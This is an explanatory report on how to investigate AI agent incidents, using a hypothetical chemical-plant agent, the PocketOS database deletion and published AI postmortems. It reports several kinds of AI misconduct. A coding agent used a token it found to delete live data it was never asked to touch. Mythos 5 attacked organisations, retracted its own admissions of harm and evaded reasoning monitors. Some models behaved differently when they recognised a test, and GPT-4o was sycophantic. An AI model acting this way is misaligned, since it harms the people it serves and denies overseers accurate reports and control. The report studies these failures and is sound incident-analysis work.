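A model's answers to later questions depend on the wording. When the institute's researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said it would, yet often attacked when left to continue. When the researchers asked instead whether the developer was real, only three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity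 in 7%.

The written reasoning is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to having understood the incident at all. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it acknowledges that they work only if the model can identify its reasons for acting and reports them honestly, whereas replays don't depend on that.

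The plant should test the explanations in the agent's reasoning by replay. If the agent mentioned the old note all six times it raised the setting, but kept raising it at the same rate in replays without the note, the note would not be the cause. Anyone questioning the agent should use a separate copy, because the question becomes part of what the agent reads next. They should also try several wordings before relying on an answer.

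### Finding the failing step in a long log

One night's log may be too long for anyone to read closely. The Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic studied, for example, involved 1,881 actions. One remedy is to have another AI system find the step where things went wrong.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced an early benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to name the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Language models have improved so much since then that these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

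Anthropic's 2026 searches are a more recent example of automated reading at scale. The first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records and missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records for technical signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but the company had no independent list of incidents to check the result against.

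Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. An investigator who uses an AI system to search a log should therefore run it twice, once on the complete log and once on only the actions and tool replies, and look closely at where the results differ.

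The step the search picks out is another hypothesis. Investigators can test it by replacing that step with a correct one and letting the agent continue from there. Some tools keep a person involved. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes one called Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators decide what to examine and check their interpretation against the record.

### Looking inside the model

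Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal values without relying on what it writes. Suppose the plant's agent received the date of the note and raised the setting anyway. It may have failed to register that the note had lapsed, or registered it and carried on. This is hard to tell from replays because the agent's output could be identical in both cases. Its internal values might differ, so reading them could in principle help.

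Anthropic used two tools of this kind. One produces a plain-language paragraph describing what a set of the model's internal values seems to represent. The other measures how closely those values resemble the ones that typically come before a particular word. For Mythos 5, the results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and the second tool only scores single words, so Anthropic gives weight to a result mainly when the two agree.

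Such tools also require access to the model's internal values. A plant that rents its agent from a provider won't have that access, but it could ask the company that trained the model to run the tools. For now, the results can support a conclusion drawn from replays, but they are too uncertain to overturn one.

### When the model recognises the test

A replay is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it would in operation. An agent that notices it is in a simulation may act more recklessly if it concludes that nothing is real, or more carefully if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct.

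Both problems affected the AISI investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised simulations too often. In broader tests with 100 simulated scenarios, it wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated.

In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 did so in none of 300 runs. Even if every run were a fair imitation of real work, the rule of three means that the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. But the later Anthropic models also suspected that someone was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

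According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Some evidence supports Anthropic's view: adding training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. This doesn't settle the institute's doubt, because a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same clean replays as one that always behaves well.

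A bad result is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI reported signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal working traffic. If the plant's agent raised the setting in a replay and explained that the reactor was obviously simulated, the plant would still have reason to worry that the agent might conclude the same about the real reactor.

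The plant can make the agent less likely to recognize a replay as a test by feeding it the sensor readings recorded that night, with their original noise and gaps, instead of invented ones. Investigators should also search the agent's reasoning in every replay for remarks about tests or simulations, and compare the rate of raises in replays with and without such remarks. Before the agent gets its permissions back, the plant can let it watch the live reactor for some weeks and propose settings, which the control software records but doesn't carry out, while operators make the actual changes. At 50 relevant situations a year, this will produce only a handful of cases, too few to show that the failure rate is low, but a single bad proposal would show that the clean replays had missed something.

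## Finding the causes outside the model and fixing them

Suppose the replays confirm that the old note led the plant's agent to raise the temperature. The plant still has to explain why the control software accepted the new value, why nobody reversed it in time and why the agent had access to the note. All of these conditions lie outside the model, and the plant can change most of them without the provider's help.

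There is little official guidance on how to look for causes outside the model. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis of incidents, but that the EU had not described how to do one. Investigators therefore borrow methods from factories, aviation and chemical engineering.

### What four methods find and miss

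The simplest method is to ask "why" about five times in a row, which Taiichi Ohno made central to Toyota's production system. At the plant, a team might find that the temperature rose because the agent followed a note, that the agent had the note because nobody had withdrawn it, and that nobody had withdrawn it because no procedure told them to. These answers could all be true and lead to a useful repair, but they depend on the first question. A team that started by asking why the operator didn't step in would end up at the alarm or the staffing rota, and might never mention the note.

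*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows how much a single chain of whys can miss. In its example, a hospital patient receives another patient's medicine. One chain leads from an unchecked wristband to a badly designed label printer. Another, equally reasonable, leads from two patients with similar names in one room to a norovirus outbreak among the nurses. A full diagram of the event has 30 causal paths and more than 75 causes, so a review that settles on one or two root causes covers less than 3% of the possible targets for repair. The percentage comes from one teaching example, and the causes surely differ in importance, but a team that has traced only one chain can't tell whether it has found an important cause.

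Card also objects to assuming that the last "why" is the best place to intervene. If nurses physically could not give medicine without scanning the wristband, the printer's design would hardly matter. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), a critique written for software engineers, recommends asking "how" instead, because asking "why" too easily leads to asking "who".

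A fault tree covers more paths. Engineers start from the loss and work down to the combinations of events that could produce it, writing "and" where all of them must happen and "or" where one is enough. The plant loses its batch if the agent raises the setting *and* the control software accepts it *and* nobody restores the old value in time, so preventing any one of the three would save the batch.

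Fault trees can also be used to estimate expected losses. The replays suggest about 1.5 temperature raises a year. If the software accepts them all and operators catch four in five, the plant would lose 0.3 batches a year, or €234,000. This calculation assumes that the operators' errors are independent of the agent's. But operators who have read the same outdated note as the agent will think the higher temperature is correct and leave it alone. In the worst case they catch none of the raises, and the expected loss is €1.17 million a year. Engineers call this kind of shared source of error a common-cause failure. An analyst can add one to the tree, but only after suspecting that it exists.

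Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees and similar tools assume that accidents happen because parts fail. Software rarely fails in that sense, and more often causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

Shappell's *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2005) describes a method that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational factors. The method is most useful across many incidents. A company that codes 40 reviews and finds poor supervision in 25 of them has found a pattern that no single review could show. At the plant, HFACS would help reviewers ask good questions about the night operator's workload and training. It fits the agent badly because its categories describe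 people. An agent doesn't get tired, and HFACS has no obvious place for code that strips the date from a note. Reviewers who record "poor supervision" as a cause also still have to find out what the supervisors knew and did.

Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a loss of control. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a management board, acts on a picture of the process and updates that picture from feedback. Investigators ask why each controller and safeguard failed to keep the process safe, looking especially for errors in the controllers' pictures.

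Leveson applies this to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and the procedure included warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

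The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly. They had no training in start-ups, and their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion. A review that stopped at operator error would have missed all of this. Leveson could not explain why the designers had left the control system unable to help during start-up, because the official report gives no reason. CAST depends on someone asking the people who made the decisions such questions.

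There is little evidence that CAST works better than other methods. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025) reports an exercise in which volunteer experts tried out methods on past accidents. One team judged that CAST had covered causes from staff up to company level and had taken days. Another team recorded one fault tree that took months and covered only equipment and staff, and another that reached as far as government. With so few trials, the differences may be due as much to the analysts and the accidents as to the methods.

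Leveson cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where a conventional study by experts produced 436 actions but missed a requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. The comparison tested STPA, a sister method of CAST that looks for hazards before an accident. Leveson is a leading advocate of both methods.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using CAST to investigate serious incidents with advanced AI, and notes that a company that has already mapped its controls with STPA could start quickly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks whether the approach carries over to systems that learn their behaviour from data, and warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake it for proof of safety.

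Wood and Allford advise using one method for the chronology, another for direct causes and a third for underlying causes. The plant could use its existing timeline, a small fault tree and then CAST, in that order. Asking "why" repeatedly is a reasonable way to start the discussion, but a poor way to reach its conclusions.

### The plant, controller by controller

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a template for CAST. For each component, investigators write down its safety responsibilities, the unsafe actions it took, the context, and the flaws in its picture of the process. Suppose interviews and records at the plant yield the following:

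| Component | Responsibility | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Keep the reactor on the recipe for the batch | It raised the temperature setting | It treated an outdated note as a current instruction |
| Limits in the control software | Reject unsafe settings | They let the new value through | Engineers had chosen one wide range for all products, to protect the vessel |
| Alarm | Warn staff in time to act | It sounded after the batch had spoiled | Its threshold also protected only the vessel |
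| Night operator | Notice and reverse bad changes | He left the setting alone | He had read the same note, and was watching two lines |
| Maintenance records | Contain only current instructions | The note was still there | Nobody had the job of withdrawing notes |
| Provider | Supply an agent fit for this use | The agent could not check whether a note had expired | The provider assumed that customers would supply only current documents |
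| Management | Decide what the agent may do, and on what evidence | They let it change settings at night | A three-month daytime trial had gone well |

No equipment broke. The limits and the alarm both existed to protect the vessel, so neither protected the batch, though they looked like two separate protections for it.

The last row needs more work, because "the trial had gone well" is what management believed. Suppose the day engineers say that they often told the agent to ignore old notes, but never recorded this because it took ten seconds. Management then saw three months without a bad change and concluded that the agent was reliable, although its reliability depended on the engineers' instructions. Nobody gave it those instructions at night. A fault tree of the lost batch would probably have missed this, since nothing the day engineers did was a fault.

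An analysis like this could go on indefinitely, tracing causes back to the provider's investors and then to how engineers are educated. A practical place to stop is where neither the plant nor anyone it can influence can change anything. The analysis should still cover the provider, because the plant can ask it for a feature or choose another supplier.

### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

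On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

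They agree on most of the sequence. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which contained the live data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

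The agent's act was clearly wrong, and its written rules prohibited this kind of thing. But the main rule it later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes. A sensible engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose covered storage volumes too. The case still shows how a written instruction leaves gaps that a technical block would not.

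Three other conditions turned the act into a disaster:

- **Permissions.** PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the same token could delete volumes. A token restricted to staging should have prevented the deletion.
- **Confirmation.** Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used an older programming interface that deleted at once. When sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, asked about this on Railway's forum, a reply confirmed the difference and said that both routes now had the delay.
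- **Backups.** The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the volume. It had to restore a copy that was three months old, while its customers faced people arriving to collect cars and had no record of their bookings.

A change to any one of these would probably have reduced the incident to a nuisance, with the same model making the same decision.

The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict a token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no restrictions and that customers had been asking for restrictions for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's limits govern which systems a token can reach, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there.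 If a token for managing the live system's domains could still delete that system's data, the existing options would not have fully solved his problem.

Crane had feared that the data was gone for good, but Railway recovered it. Abdelwahab says that the command had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact, and Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday. Crane still has a strong complaint, because customers can't plan around backups they don't know about, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway had not been able to tell him whether recovery was possible.

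They also disagree about who was to blame. Crane called the event a failure by Cursor and Railway, and deferred the question of the model's responsibility. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Both descriptions are accurate, but Crane's omits that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and Cooper's omits that Railway had kept an interface without the safeguard it used elsewhere. ABC News, which published Leib's article, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed none.

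Crane presented the agent's written "confession" as proof of what went wrong. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a ServiceNow article, rightly warns that such an explanation may not reflect what caused the deletion, and recommends session logs instead. But it also relies on the confession to argue that the model understood its rules and that the surrounding architecture was therefore to blame. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, which may explain why it blames the architecture. None of these accounts includes replays, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4.6 would delete the volume one time in two or one in a thousand.

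Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the old interface and to the backups themselves. Abdelwahab concludes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of this command, but an agent with the same token might still do harm that delaying deletions would not prevent.

### What AI companies publish about their own failures

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's second, longer account of the GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Its most useful part covers the decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It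 also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Few companies publish an organisational explanation like this one. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery stopped, so the proposed cause remains a hypothesis. It also did not explain who weighed the testers' doubts against the good numbers, or what pressure they were under to release. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, but how effective that is depends on who can overrule the block.

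Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September 2025. The company traced each to its technical source. The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The second made servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips.

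Engineers could learn a good deal from this account, which also explains why the faults were hard to find: they overlapped, Anthropic's tests missed what users were noticing, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. It explains less well why weeks of complaints led to so little, and it doesn't measure how much worse the affected answers were. Most of the promised repairs, such as more sensitive tests and continuous checks on live systems, would help Anthropic notice the next fault sooner but would not make one less likely.

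Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of Claude's attacks on real organisations is stronger as causal analysis, because the company tested its explanations by replay. Railway's post about the PocketOS deletion covers the permissions and safeguards around the agent, which Anthropic's experiments do not, but it does not explain why the old interface had gone so long without the delay. A plant seeking a model for its own review would do well to combine the two and be as candid as OpenAI was about the release decision.

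### Ranking the repairs

In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published *RCA²*, a guide to hospital reviews. The second "A" stands for "actions", because hospitals were finding causes and then doing little about them. The guide sorts corrective actions by how far they depend on people remembering to do the right thing, and asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action in each review. The examples from the plant and PocketOS below are additions:

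| Strength | Kinds of action in *RCA²* | At the plant | At PocketOS and Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, devices that block an error, simpler processes | The control software rejects any setting outside the recipe for the current batch | The agent's token cannot reach live data |
| Intermediate | Software improvements, checklists, lower workload | The operator's screen highlights each change by the agent and the document behind it | Deletions wait 48 hours |
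| Weaker | Warnings, double checks, new policies, training | Retrain the night shift; add "ignore notes for completed work" to the prompt | Tell staff not to leave tokens in files; add another rule for the agent |

The 48-hour delay could count as stronger, but it works only if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

Training ranks low because it leaves the conditions as they were. The night operator will still be watching two lines at 02:10, his screen will still show no reason for the change, and in a year somebody else may have his job. Hospitals often choose low-ranked actions like training anyway, because they are cheap and nobody objects to them.

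*RCA²* predates AI agents and does not mention prompts, but a new line in a prompt belongs in the same category for much the same reason: it tells the model to behave differently but leaves it able to do the harmful thing. The PocketOS agent had rules, and in Anthropic's replays a reminder lost much of its effect after only a few more steps of work. Suppose that the new line at the plant stops nine raises in ten when it is fresh, but only four in ten late in a long shift. The expected loss would then be between €117,000 and €702,000 a year. A hard limit in the control software applies equally at any hour. The plant may as well add the line, since it costs nothing, but should not count it as the repair.

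The strongest fix is not always the best. A hard limit on the wrong variable is useless, and one set too tightly could stop operators from responding to an emergency. Card similarly argues that blocking the immediate error is usually the surest way to prevent the same accident, while changing a careless culture, a more distant cause, is slower but affects almost everything else the organisation does. At the plant, the recipe limit would prevent a repeat of this loss, and requiring day staff to record every correction they give the agent would help management judge the next request to extend the agent's powers.

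Each action also needs an owner, a date and a test. To test limits, an engineer should use the agent's own account in a simulator to send the control software a forbidden setting and confirm that the software refuses it, rather than just record that the limits were reviewed. ServiceNow suggests checking again 30 days after an incident whether the same behaviour would now run into a barrier.

### Blameless review and who escapes it

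In a blameless review, investigators assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and the organisation promises not to punish them for what they tell the review. The practice is common in software companies. It has a practical benefit, since the plant would never have learned about the day engineers' unrecorded corrections if the engineers had expected a reprimand. Without this protection, reviews tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Wong (2021) says in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that detailed analyses of hospital incidents often concentrate on errors by frontline staff and are full of blame.

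Critics object that a review that blames nobody suits the people who made the big decisions. The night operator had little power over his workload or his screen. The managers who extended the agent's permissions had a choice, and a review can avoid holding them responsible for it by writing that "the organisation lacked a process for assessing AI autonomy". Card lists weaknesses of hospital reviews that Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) identified in *The problem with root cause analysis*. They include a confused approach to blame and the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that none of them has to answer for it. Wood and Allford add that a company investigating itself has little motivation to criticise itself.

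The objection is good, but it applies more to vague reviews than to blameless ones. Reviewers can promise not to punish anyone and still record that the operations director approved night-time control on 3 March, based on a trial report that left out the engineers' corrections. For each decision, they should record the role of the person who made it, the date, the information available at the time and the alternatives people considered. The director should not commission the review or approve its findings.

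Questions of liability and discipline belong in a separate process. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what groups of AI agents do, argues that one record can support both a blame-free analysis and the account of who caused how much harm that insurers and courts need. That seems right for logs, which are the same whoever reads them, but it is harder for interviews, because a witness who expects a lawyer to read the transcript will say less. *RCA²* also limits the protection of blame-free analysis, recommending that hospitals handle criminal and deliberately unsafe acts elsewhere.

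One way to check whether a blameless review was fair is to look at who was assigned the corrective actions. If the reviewers assigned all of them to the night-shift operators and none to the people who gave the agent its permissions, they have implicitly blamed the operators.

### What a finished review should contain

Readers can use the table below to judge a review written by others. It applies to incidents of any size, though a near miss may need only a one-page review.

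| Element | Adequate work | Sign of an inadequate review |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Begins with the decisions that gave the agent its powers, and cites a record for each entry | Begins minutes before the failure, or includes guesses about what the agent believed |
| Evidence | Lists what investigators preserved, what they lost and who holds the rest | Relies on screenshots and the agent's own explanation |
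| The agent's decision | Compares rival explanations and gives the number of replays with the result of each | Says that the model "hallucinated" or "went rogue" |
| Safeguards | Explains why each limit, alarm and approval step failed to prevent the harm | Mentions only the safeguards that broke |
| People | Describes what staff could see and why their actions made sense to them | Finds that someone should have been more careful |
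| Management decisions | Names the role, the date and the information available | Refers to "a lack of process" that nobody was responsible for |
| Provider | Separates what the provider confirmed from what the plant inferred | Repeats the provider's statement, or blames the provider without asking |
| Earlier warnings | Searches for near misses and for corrections that staff made informally | Calls the event unprecedented without having looked |
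| Corrective actions | Includes at least one that works even if people and the model forget | Consists of training, reminders and a new line in the prompt |
| Follow-up | Gives each action an owner, a date and a test that it could fail | Marks actions as complete once someone has written the document |
| Open questions | States what remains unknown and what would change the conclusion | Names one root cause with complete confidence |
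| Decision on restarting | Says whether the agent may resume, with which permissions, and who accepted the remaining risk | Leaves the agent running because nobody decided otherwise |

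## What an insurer's incident report asks for

An insurer's claims staff want to know whether an insured event caused the loss, whether an exclusion applies, when the loss happened and how much it cost. Most of a finished review seldom affects the payment.

### From notice to payment

The plant starts by giving notice, which means telling an insurer about a loss, a claim or circumstances that may lead to one. It should write to every insurer whose policy might cover the incident. A property policy may cover the batch and the downtime, a cyber policy may cover failures of computer systems, and a liability policy covers claims by other people. According to an article on Mondaq, a website for law firms' commentary, interruption losses involving AI may fall under either cyber or property cover.

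The notice can be short. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers. Its commercial property form requires prompt notice with a description of the property and then, as soon as possible, an account of how, when and where the damage happened. On the first morning the plant could write: "At 02:10 an automated agent raised the temperature setting of a reactor. A batch worth about €180,000 is off specification and the line has stopped. We are preserving records and investigating." Every statement comes from a record, so the plant is unlikely to have to retract any.

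Many liability policies cover claims that arrive during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. They often let the policyholder give notice of circumstances that might lead to a claim, so that a later claim falls under the current policy. For example, if a plant's policy ends on 31 December and the plant reports in December that a customer might sue over a late delivery, that policy can still cover the claim if the customer sues in March. This could matter a great deal if the insurer adds an AI exclusion in January.

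A plant that waits six weeks for its review to finish before telling its insurer runs a serious risk of not being paid. In most US states, an insurer whose policy covers events during the policy year can refuse payment for late notice only if the delay harmed it. Courts are much stricter about policies that require the customer to report a claim within the policy year. In England, the insurer may be able to refuse even if the delay did no harm, provided the policy makes timely notice a condition of payment. The harm would be easy to show at the plant because by week six the provider would have deleted the session log, and staff might have disposed of the batch before anyone took a sample.

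Once notified, the insurer appoints an adjuster, who investigates and values the claim. Some of the adjuster's questions may concern the application for the policy (the proposal form). *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to London underwriters, includes questions about AI for insurers to put on this form. If the plant wrote in January that the agent worked only in the daytime under an engineer's supervision, and managers began letting it run at night in March, the insurer will want to know whether anyone reported the change.

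The insurer may then ask for a proof of loss, a signed and often sworn statement of the claim. ISO's property form gives the policyholder 60 days from the request to return it. The table below follows the usual American form, with answers for the plant.

| What the form requires | The plant's answer |
|---|---|
| Date and hour of the loss | The night of the incident, from 02:10 |
| Cause and origin | A batch overheated after an automated change to the reactor's temperature setting |
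| Who owned the property or had an interest in it | The plant; no lender |
| Changes in use or ownership since the policy began | Night-time control by the agent since March |
| Other insurance | A cyber policy with another insurer |
| Value of the property and amount of the loss | €180,000 for the batch and €600,000 for the stoppage, with accounts attached |
| Amount claimed | €440,000 |
| Declaration | The plant did not bring about the loss deliberately or hide any material fact |

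The usual form has a line or two for cause and origin. The plant's review may need ten pages to cover them, but a claims handler can process the claim from the single sentence in the table.

For a larger or disputed loss, the insurer brings in experts. Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026) describes the team that may be needed to investigate a serious failure of AI-controlled machinery. Engineers examine the equipment, human factors specialists look at whether anyone had a fair chance to intervene, and digital investigators reconstruct what the machine detected and which commands it issued. Financial experts measure the loss. Insurers and lawyers can influence what such experts put in writing.

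The policyholder has to cooperate with the insurer's investigation. Under ISO's property form, the insurer may inspect the damage, take samples, examine the accounts and question the policyholder under oath. The policyholder must give accurate facts, including inconvenient ones, and a company that knowingly misstates something important can lose the whole claim. It does not have to guess, so if the plant's engineers suspect the note but have not yet run the replays, they should say so.

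Liability policies also restrict what a company may promise others. Under ISO's general liability form, a policyholder who makes a payment or assumes an obligation without the insurer's consent bears the cost itself, except for first aid. The plant can tell a customer that the delivery will be late because a batch overheated. If the sales director adds that the plant was negligent and will cover the customer's losses, the insurer may refuse to reimburse the plant.

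The insurer then decides whether the policy covers the loss. It often begins by reserving its rights, which means it investigates, and may pay part of the claim, without conceding that the policy applies. The plant generally has to prove that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

Once it has paid, the insurer can usually take over the plant's right to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the agent's provider. The reason for the agent's decision starts to matter to the insurer at this stage. The insurer may have a case against the provider if replays show that the agent ignored a plain statement that the maintenance had ended, but probably not if the plant's own undated note misled the agent. The contract may also limit recovery. If it caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, say €60,000, the insurer would recover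 at most that much of the €440,000 it paid. The plant must also avoid signing away the claim after the loss, for instance by releasing the provider from liability in exchange for free service.

### What the plant's claim is worth

Suppose the plant's policy covers both the batch and lost profit. The insurer pays nothing for the first 12 hours of downtime (the waiting period), and the plant bears the first €100,000 of the loss (the deductible).

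| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime after the waiting period | (30 − 12) hours × €20,000 | €360,000 |
| Ruined batch | | €180,000 |
| Deductible | | −€100,000 |
| Payment | | €440,000 |

The plant still bears €340,000 of its €780,000 loss: €240,000 for the first 12 hours and the €100,000 deductible.

The two sides can dispute every line. In some policies the waiting period is only a threshold, so a stoppage longer than 12 hours counts from the first hour, which would raise the payment to €680,000. If the plant ran extra shifts and made up six hours of production at no extra cost, the insurer would deduct about €120,000. The accountants will also ask whether €180,000 is what the batch cost to make or what it would have sold for, and whether anyone will buy it at a lower grade.

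None of these arguments about the figure depends on whether the agent overlooked the date on the note, misunderstood it or never received it. The plant and its insurer could therefore agree on €440,000 within a month and close the file while the engineers are still running replays.

### How the payment could fall to nothing

Property policies commonly cover lost profit only if physical damage to property caused the interruption. Overheating changed the chemistry of the batch, so the plant has a good argument that the damage was physical. An insurer might reply that the material is intact and just doesn't meet a specification. If the insurer is right, the plant loses its claim for the downtime as well as the batch.

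Even if the insurer accepts the damage, it can ask how much of the stoppage the damage caused. Suppose operators cleaned out the reactor in 10 hours, and the line stood idle for another 20 while managers decided whether they could trust the controls. If the insurer counts only the 10 hours of cleaning, they fall within the waiting period, and it would pay only €80,000 for the batch, after the deductible. Keeping the line stopped until managers understand the failure may be the right decision for safety, but the company would bear the loss of €20,000 an hour itself.

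| Reading of the policy | Payment |
|---|---|
| Waiting period is only a threshold | €680,000 |
| Terms as first assumed | €440,000 |
| Damage caused only 10 of the 30 hours | €80,000 |
| Policy requires physical damage and the batch does not qualify | €0 |
| An exclusion applies to the whole loss | €0 |

The exclusion in the last row need not mention AI. ISO's broadest standard form for the causes of property damage excludes harm to stock from "changes in or extremes of temperature", which fits the plant's loss fairly well. Since 2019, London insurers have had a standard cyber clause for property policies, LMA5400, which excludes losses from errors in operating a computer system unless a fire or explosion follows. An agent that enters a bad setting in control software could fall within that exclusion. The plant's cyber policy might not cover the loss either. It might exclude damage to physical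 goods, or it might pay for downtime only when computers fail, and the plant's computers kept working all night.

An explicit AI exclusion would be simpler for the insurer to apply. In English law, when an insured cause and an excluded cause combine to produce a loss, the exclusion generally prevails. A root-cause review of the night might list seven contributing factors, all worth fixing, but an insurer with a broad AI exclusion may need to prove only that the agent was one of them.

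This gives everyone a financial interest in how they describe the cause. Phillips (2026) warns in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that a broad exclusion could let an insurer deny a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, describe the reverse problem in professional liability insurance, where an underwriter may cover a person's failure to catch an AI system's mistake but not a fault in the customer's own systems. A company with such a policy would gain financially if its review blamed the employee. The plant should therefore settle its review's findings before anyone works out which cause the policy would cover.

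### AI exclusions and AI cover in 2026

In January 2026 three optional ISO exclusions for US general liability policies took effect. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions of them by Verisk, ISO's parent company:

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
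- **CG 40 48** excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

These forms concern harm to other people, so they would not affect the plant's claim for its own batch and downtime. They could matter if the overheated reactor had released fumes that injured a neighbour. The insurer would then have to show that the agent met the form's definition of generative AI. An agent built on a language model would probably meet it, but an older controller that only calculates numbers might not.

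Nobody knows how widely insurers use the exclusions. Phillips counts more than 60 US insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have put them into policies. RAND, a US research institute, examined insurers' filings for a September 2026 report. According to *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026), ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had added these exclusions.

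Some insurers have gone further. Hinton describes an exclusion that Berkley filed for specialty policies, which extends to a company's use of AI, its staff training, its suppliers and its public statements about AI. Lathrop GPM, a US law firm, warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger some exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

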